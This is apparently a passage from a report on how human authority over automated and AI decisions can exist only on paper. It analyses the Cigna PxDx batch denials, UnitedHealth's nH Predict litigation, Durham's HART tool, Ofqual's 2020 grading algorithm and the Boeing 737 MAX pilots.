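The organisations were at very different stages of adopting AI. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI generated 22 per cent of production code. At a national government ministry, 94 per cent of staff used generative AI every day while the policies for it were still in draft. One engineer at a software-services company called AI "a genius junior engineer" that needed constant validation. An architect of driver-assistance systems was working towards a standard of one failure in 100 million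 hours, which a colleague's review could not verify.

The researchers propose that an organisation should give AI only as much authority as its other arrangements can support, including testing, technical containment, traceability and the skills of its staff. On this view, moving to a human on the loop could be sound in a team with thorough automated tests but reckless in one that relied on an engineer to spot mistakes. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. It is a more useful guide than a general forecast that people will become less involved, because it specifies what a company should have in place first.

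The interviewees were architects, technical leads and heads of department, chosen for their experience and the variety of their industries. The interviews can't show how common a practice is, and senior people may describe the process they designed rather than the one their staff follow. For example, a head of lending could truthfully say that officers approve each refusal, but not know that the officers spend 90 seconds on it.

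Surveys reach more people but often ask about attitudes. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 24 per cent of the software professionals surveyed had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI, while 30 per cent trusted it a little or not at all. Google, which ran the survey and sells AI tools, suggests that the low trust could mean people use AI to support their judgement and not to replace it. That is possible, but a tired developer can distrust a tool and still approve its work.

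Asking reviewers directly whether they have enough time and authority would be more useful, but their answers would also have limits. A reviewer can report that her manager discourages overrides or that she never finishes her queue, which an employer would struggle to learn from a log. But she cannot report errors she missed, and she may believe that she makes the decisions when she mostly confirms the system's output, as many employers in the ICO's recruitment study seem to have believed about their staff. If her manager will see the answers, she also has a reason to say that she checks everything. Her employer can at least check what she says about her pace against its rota and case counts.

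Research on the tools that companies use to govern AI has a similar gap. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) selected 44 studies of practical mechanisms, such as monitoring, audit logs and approval gates, from 2,590 records. Many of the studies proposed a design or a prototype, and fewer tested one under realistic working conditions or over a long period. The two screeners often disagreed at first about which papers to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. Still, the mechanisms in these studies rarely connected a warning from a running system with the person who was accountable for it.

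## Cases in which human authority existed only on paper

Lawsuits and investigations can uncover details that surveys and usage data miss, such as what information a reviewer had when signing a decision. In one of the best-documented cases, doctors at an American health insurer signed denials in batches. Not every system in these cases uses AI, and the insurer insists that its own does not, but in each case people had a formal role in decisions that software largely shaped or carried out.

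### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the insurer Cigna. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply medical expertise. Patients suing Cigna allege that its plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

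For some tests and treatments, Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses that justified it. Cigna paid the claim if they matched and sent it to a medical director if they didn't. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who put the pace at 50 claims in ten seconds.

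According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. The directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

Cigna had a financial reason not to review these claims properly. An ordinary denial passed through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, having previously paid every claim for it without opening a file. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors spent almost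 no time on each denial.

Cigna disputes this account. In a statement on its website, it describes PxDx as simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says it pays 94 per cent of the claims automatically, medical directors review those where the codes don't match, and a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It also says that the process denies nobody care because it applies only after treatment, that the savings go to its clients, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

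Some of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were 6 per cent of the claims that PxDx handled, the process covered about five million claims in two months, so even a small share of denials could affect many people. The relevant dispute is over what counts as "review". Cigna says its directors had the authority to approve or deny claims and the medical training to judge them. If the former employees are right, the directors lacked the information and time to do so. The radiologists in the automation bias experiments could see the mammogram when they followed a wrong suggestion, but a Cigna doctor who never opened the file had nothing to check the software against.

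### A medical director who "pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025 and allowed part of the case to continue. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

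He also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that the doctors, with 1.2 seconds per claim, allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. The Amsterdam judges had reasoned similarly when they dismissed Uber's human reviewers as symbolic.

Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out that a ruling of this kind does not decide the merits, because the judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. Drozd's use of the 1.2-second figure does not confirm it, since he took it from the patients' complaint, which repeated it from the press investigation. His reading of the promise is more useful to other organisations, because if a company promises that a particular professional will decide, a court may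 require that person to do more than click a button.

Drozd dismissed other parts of the case. None of the six patients had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the benefits they wanted. Three also could not challenge PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that these patients had never received one. The patients alleged that Cigna often hides its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. A patient who wants to prove that nobody read her file depends heavily on the insurer's records.

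In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By late August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a wider class. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut, and no court had yet ruled on whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed the claims.

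### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, also depends on a promise. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public health programme for older Americans. According to Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the plan materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions. Their central allegation, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), is that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth breached those terms by using an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage.

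The two sides agree on some facts about Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first plaintiff. He entered a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, and was receiving physical therapy in early July. UnitedHealth then refused to keep paying for his care. Appeals on his behalf failed, and the later services remained uncovered. He has since died. UnitedHealth Group admits these facts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, but denies nearly everything else, including any liability.

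What UnitedHealth's clinicians could see and do is still in dispute. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports an allegation that nH Predict overrode physicians' decisions. A clinician at the insurer who wanted to approve care but could not would have lacked authority, whereas one who could have approved it but followed the prediction might have had too little time or been under pressure from managers. The public record does not yet show whether either happened.

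In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the plaintiffs' document requests, fully or in part, in six of seven categories, and those documents may provide useful evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) later gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. As of September the court had not certified a class or decided whether the allegations were true.

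The court had already dismissed most of the original claims. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) explains that federal Medicare law displaced several state-law claims, and that the surviving claims concern breaches of the plan's own terms. If those terms had not mentioned who decides, the plaintiffs would probably have had little left to sue over. An insurer's lawyers could conclude that deleting the promise is safer than honouring it, just as ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague. A law like California's prevents this, because the duty applies whatever the plan says.

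### Durham's risk tool

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017. HART rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. The force described it as support for its officers, who kept the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), officers frequently followed the recommendation in practice, and observers feared that they relied on it too much.

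The evidence the EDPS gives does not support its firm conclusion that this is a classic case of automation bias. It includes no override rate, no measure of how often HART was wrong and no comparison with decisions officers made without it. In the Wisconsin trial, the decisions of judges who never saw a risk score still matched it in more than half of cases. Durham's officers may likewise have agreed with HART because they had reached the same view themselves. They could presumably read the case file and speak to the suspect, so it is unclear whether they lacked anything a reviewer needs.

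HART also raises a doubt about Relins and Birks's argument that a tool built for one task, such as predicting reoffending, makes it straightforward to specify where automated judgement ends and human responsibility begins. Durham specified that HART supplied one of three labels and the officer decided, yet observers still worried that HART was deciding. A force can easily write down that division of work, but it needs evidence, such as the comparison group in Wisconsin, to learn whether officers keep to it.

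### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, pupils in England did not sit their GCSEs and A-levels, the exams taken at about 16 and 18, because of the pandemic. Some teachers predict grades more generously than others, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades using each school's past results. Many students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and those from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered disproportionately. A strong student could lose a grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly.

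Ofqual's advisory group provided outside scrutiny on paper, but it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society, a professional body, offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

The advisers lacked authority, and more training or better explanations would not have given it to them. Teachers knew the students but could not restore a grade, and statisticians outside Ofqual had the skill to examine the method but little access to it. Only Ofqual and the government could drop the algorithm. They did so within days of the A-level results, after public protest, and let students keep their teachers' grades.

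Ofqual could have avoided this by giving someone the power to delay the results, or by letting schools challenge individual grades before publication. An advisory group can still be useful if its advice is public, because the regulator then has to explain why it rejected a warning. But an organisation should not count such a group as the human oversight required by an oversight clause, since its members cannot check, change or stop anything.

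### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots have much stronger formal authority than an advisory group. They command the aircraft, can see and feel what it is doing, and depend for their lives on correcting a fault. They would be nearly ideal overseers if authority and motivation were enough.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. According to the EDPS, Boeing assumed that MCAS would handle structured tasks and pilots would deal with anything unusual. But MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Boeing had told pilots little about how it worked, and their training was inadequate, so they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board.

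The pilots lacked information and training, and an in-flight emergency left them very little time to make up for either. Bainbridge had warned of this difficulty in 1983. Cigna's doctors faced no emergency. The insurer could have given them the file and ten more minutes, but it chose a process that, according to former employees, gave them neither.

The EDPS also attributes the crashes partly to "overreliance on automation", although it says in the same passage that pilots had come to distrust MCAS. The crews were struggling against the software, so the description fits Boeing better. The company relied on a division of work between pilots and software that failed in practice.

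### An outside doctor reverses a denial

Human review has also corrected a PxDx denial, but only after the patient persisted. In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test for persistent bone pain, which confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. In a letter signed by the director who denied 121,000 claims in two months, Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary.

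Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then requested an external review, as his plan allowed. A doctor from outside Cigna read his medical record and concluded that the test was necessary and appropriate because he risked bone fractures without supplements. Cigna eventually paid for the test.

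The outside doctor had the relevant record, enough time to read it and a recognised role in settling the dispute, and did not work for Cigna. That independence may have mattered, because Cigna's second doctor had evidently consulted the records too and reached the opposite result. The two doctors may also simply have disagreed about medicine. Cigna maintains that vitamin D tests are useful only for certain diagnoses, although it lists more than 200.

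This review came seven months after the test, so it corrected the decision rather than preventing it. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, who also had their own information, came closer to preventing wrong decisions when they disregarded some faulty risk scores.

A right of appeal helps only the people who use it, and Cigna estimated in one document that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals and leave 285,000 claims that no doctor had looked at again. Some physicians would have resubmitted the claim with a different code, as Cigna suggests, which could fix a clerical mistake. But the patients who most need a human decision may not know they can ask for one, or may pay the bill because disputing it would take too long.

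### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to a person in the position of those pilots. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may likewise take the moral and legal blame for a failure that she could barely control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

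The captain of the USS John McCain, whom the navy charged with homicide, is a clear example. The 737 MAX case fits at least partly. The pilots were the last people who could have prevented the crashes, so a description that begins with their hesitation makes them look responsible. Judging them fairly requires knowing what Boeing had left out of their training. The EDPS provides that context and treats Boeing's assumption as the underlying mistake.

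The concept fits the other cases less well. The patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, not the doctors who signed the letters, although ProPublica named several of Cigna's medical directors and patients may well blame the person whose signature is on the denial. Unlike the pilots, those doctors knew that they were denying claims without reading the files and had time to object, if the former employees' account is accurate. It would be reasonable to hold them partly responsible, though less than the executives who designed the process and measured their speed.

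Ofqual's advisers had so little power that nobody could plausibly have blamed them for the grades. The concerns about HART involved officers' reliance on it in general, not a particular officer who took the blame for a wrong label.

The doctor in the Cigna case may have been most useful to the company before anyone assigned blame, because her signature let Cigna argue that a physician had made the decision and that the company had therefore kept its promise. This is closer to Green's warning about false reassurance than to a moral crumple zone, and it calls for a different remedy. Protecting operators from unfair blame would help the captain and the pilots, but it would not help a Cigna patient, who needs someone to read her file.

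### Why cases cannot show how often authority fails

The cases are good evidence of how human authority can fail, and they show that different failures need different remedies. They can't be used to estimate the share of doctors, police officers or regulators who only appear to decide, because journalists and lawyers look for failures and would not be interested in a denial that a careful doctor corrected.

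Appeal figures do not show how accurate the PxDx batch denials were. In 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance authorisation for treatment, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 100 refusals, then, patients appealed about 20 and won about 16. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate could be anywhere between 16 and 96 per cent, because nobody tested the other 80 refusals. The figures also come from advance authorisation, a different process from PxDx, so they would not measure the accuracy of the batch denials even if patients had appealed every refusal.

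An insurer could check for wrong denials by giving outside doctors the full medical records for a random sample of denials, much as the recruitment company could recheck a sample of its rejections. It could then repeat the review with its own doctors, giving half of them the full records and the other half only what they normally see, to measure how many wrong denials the missing information causes.
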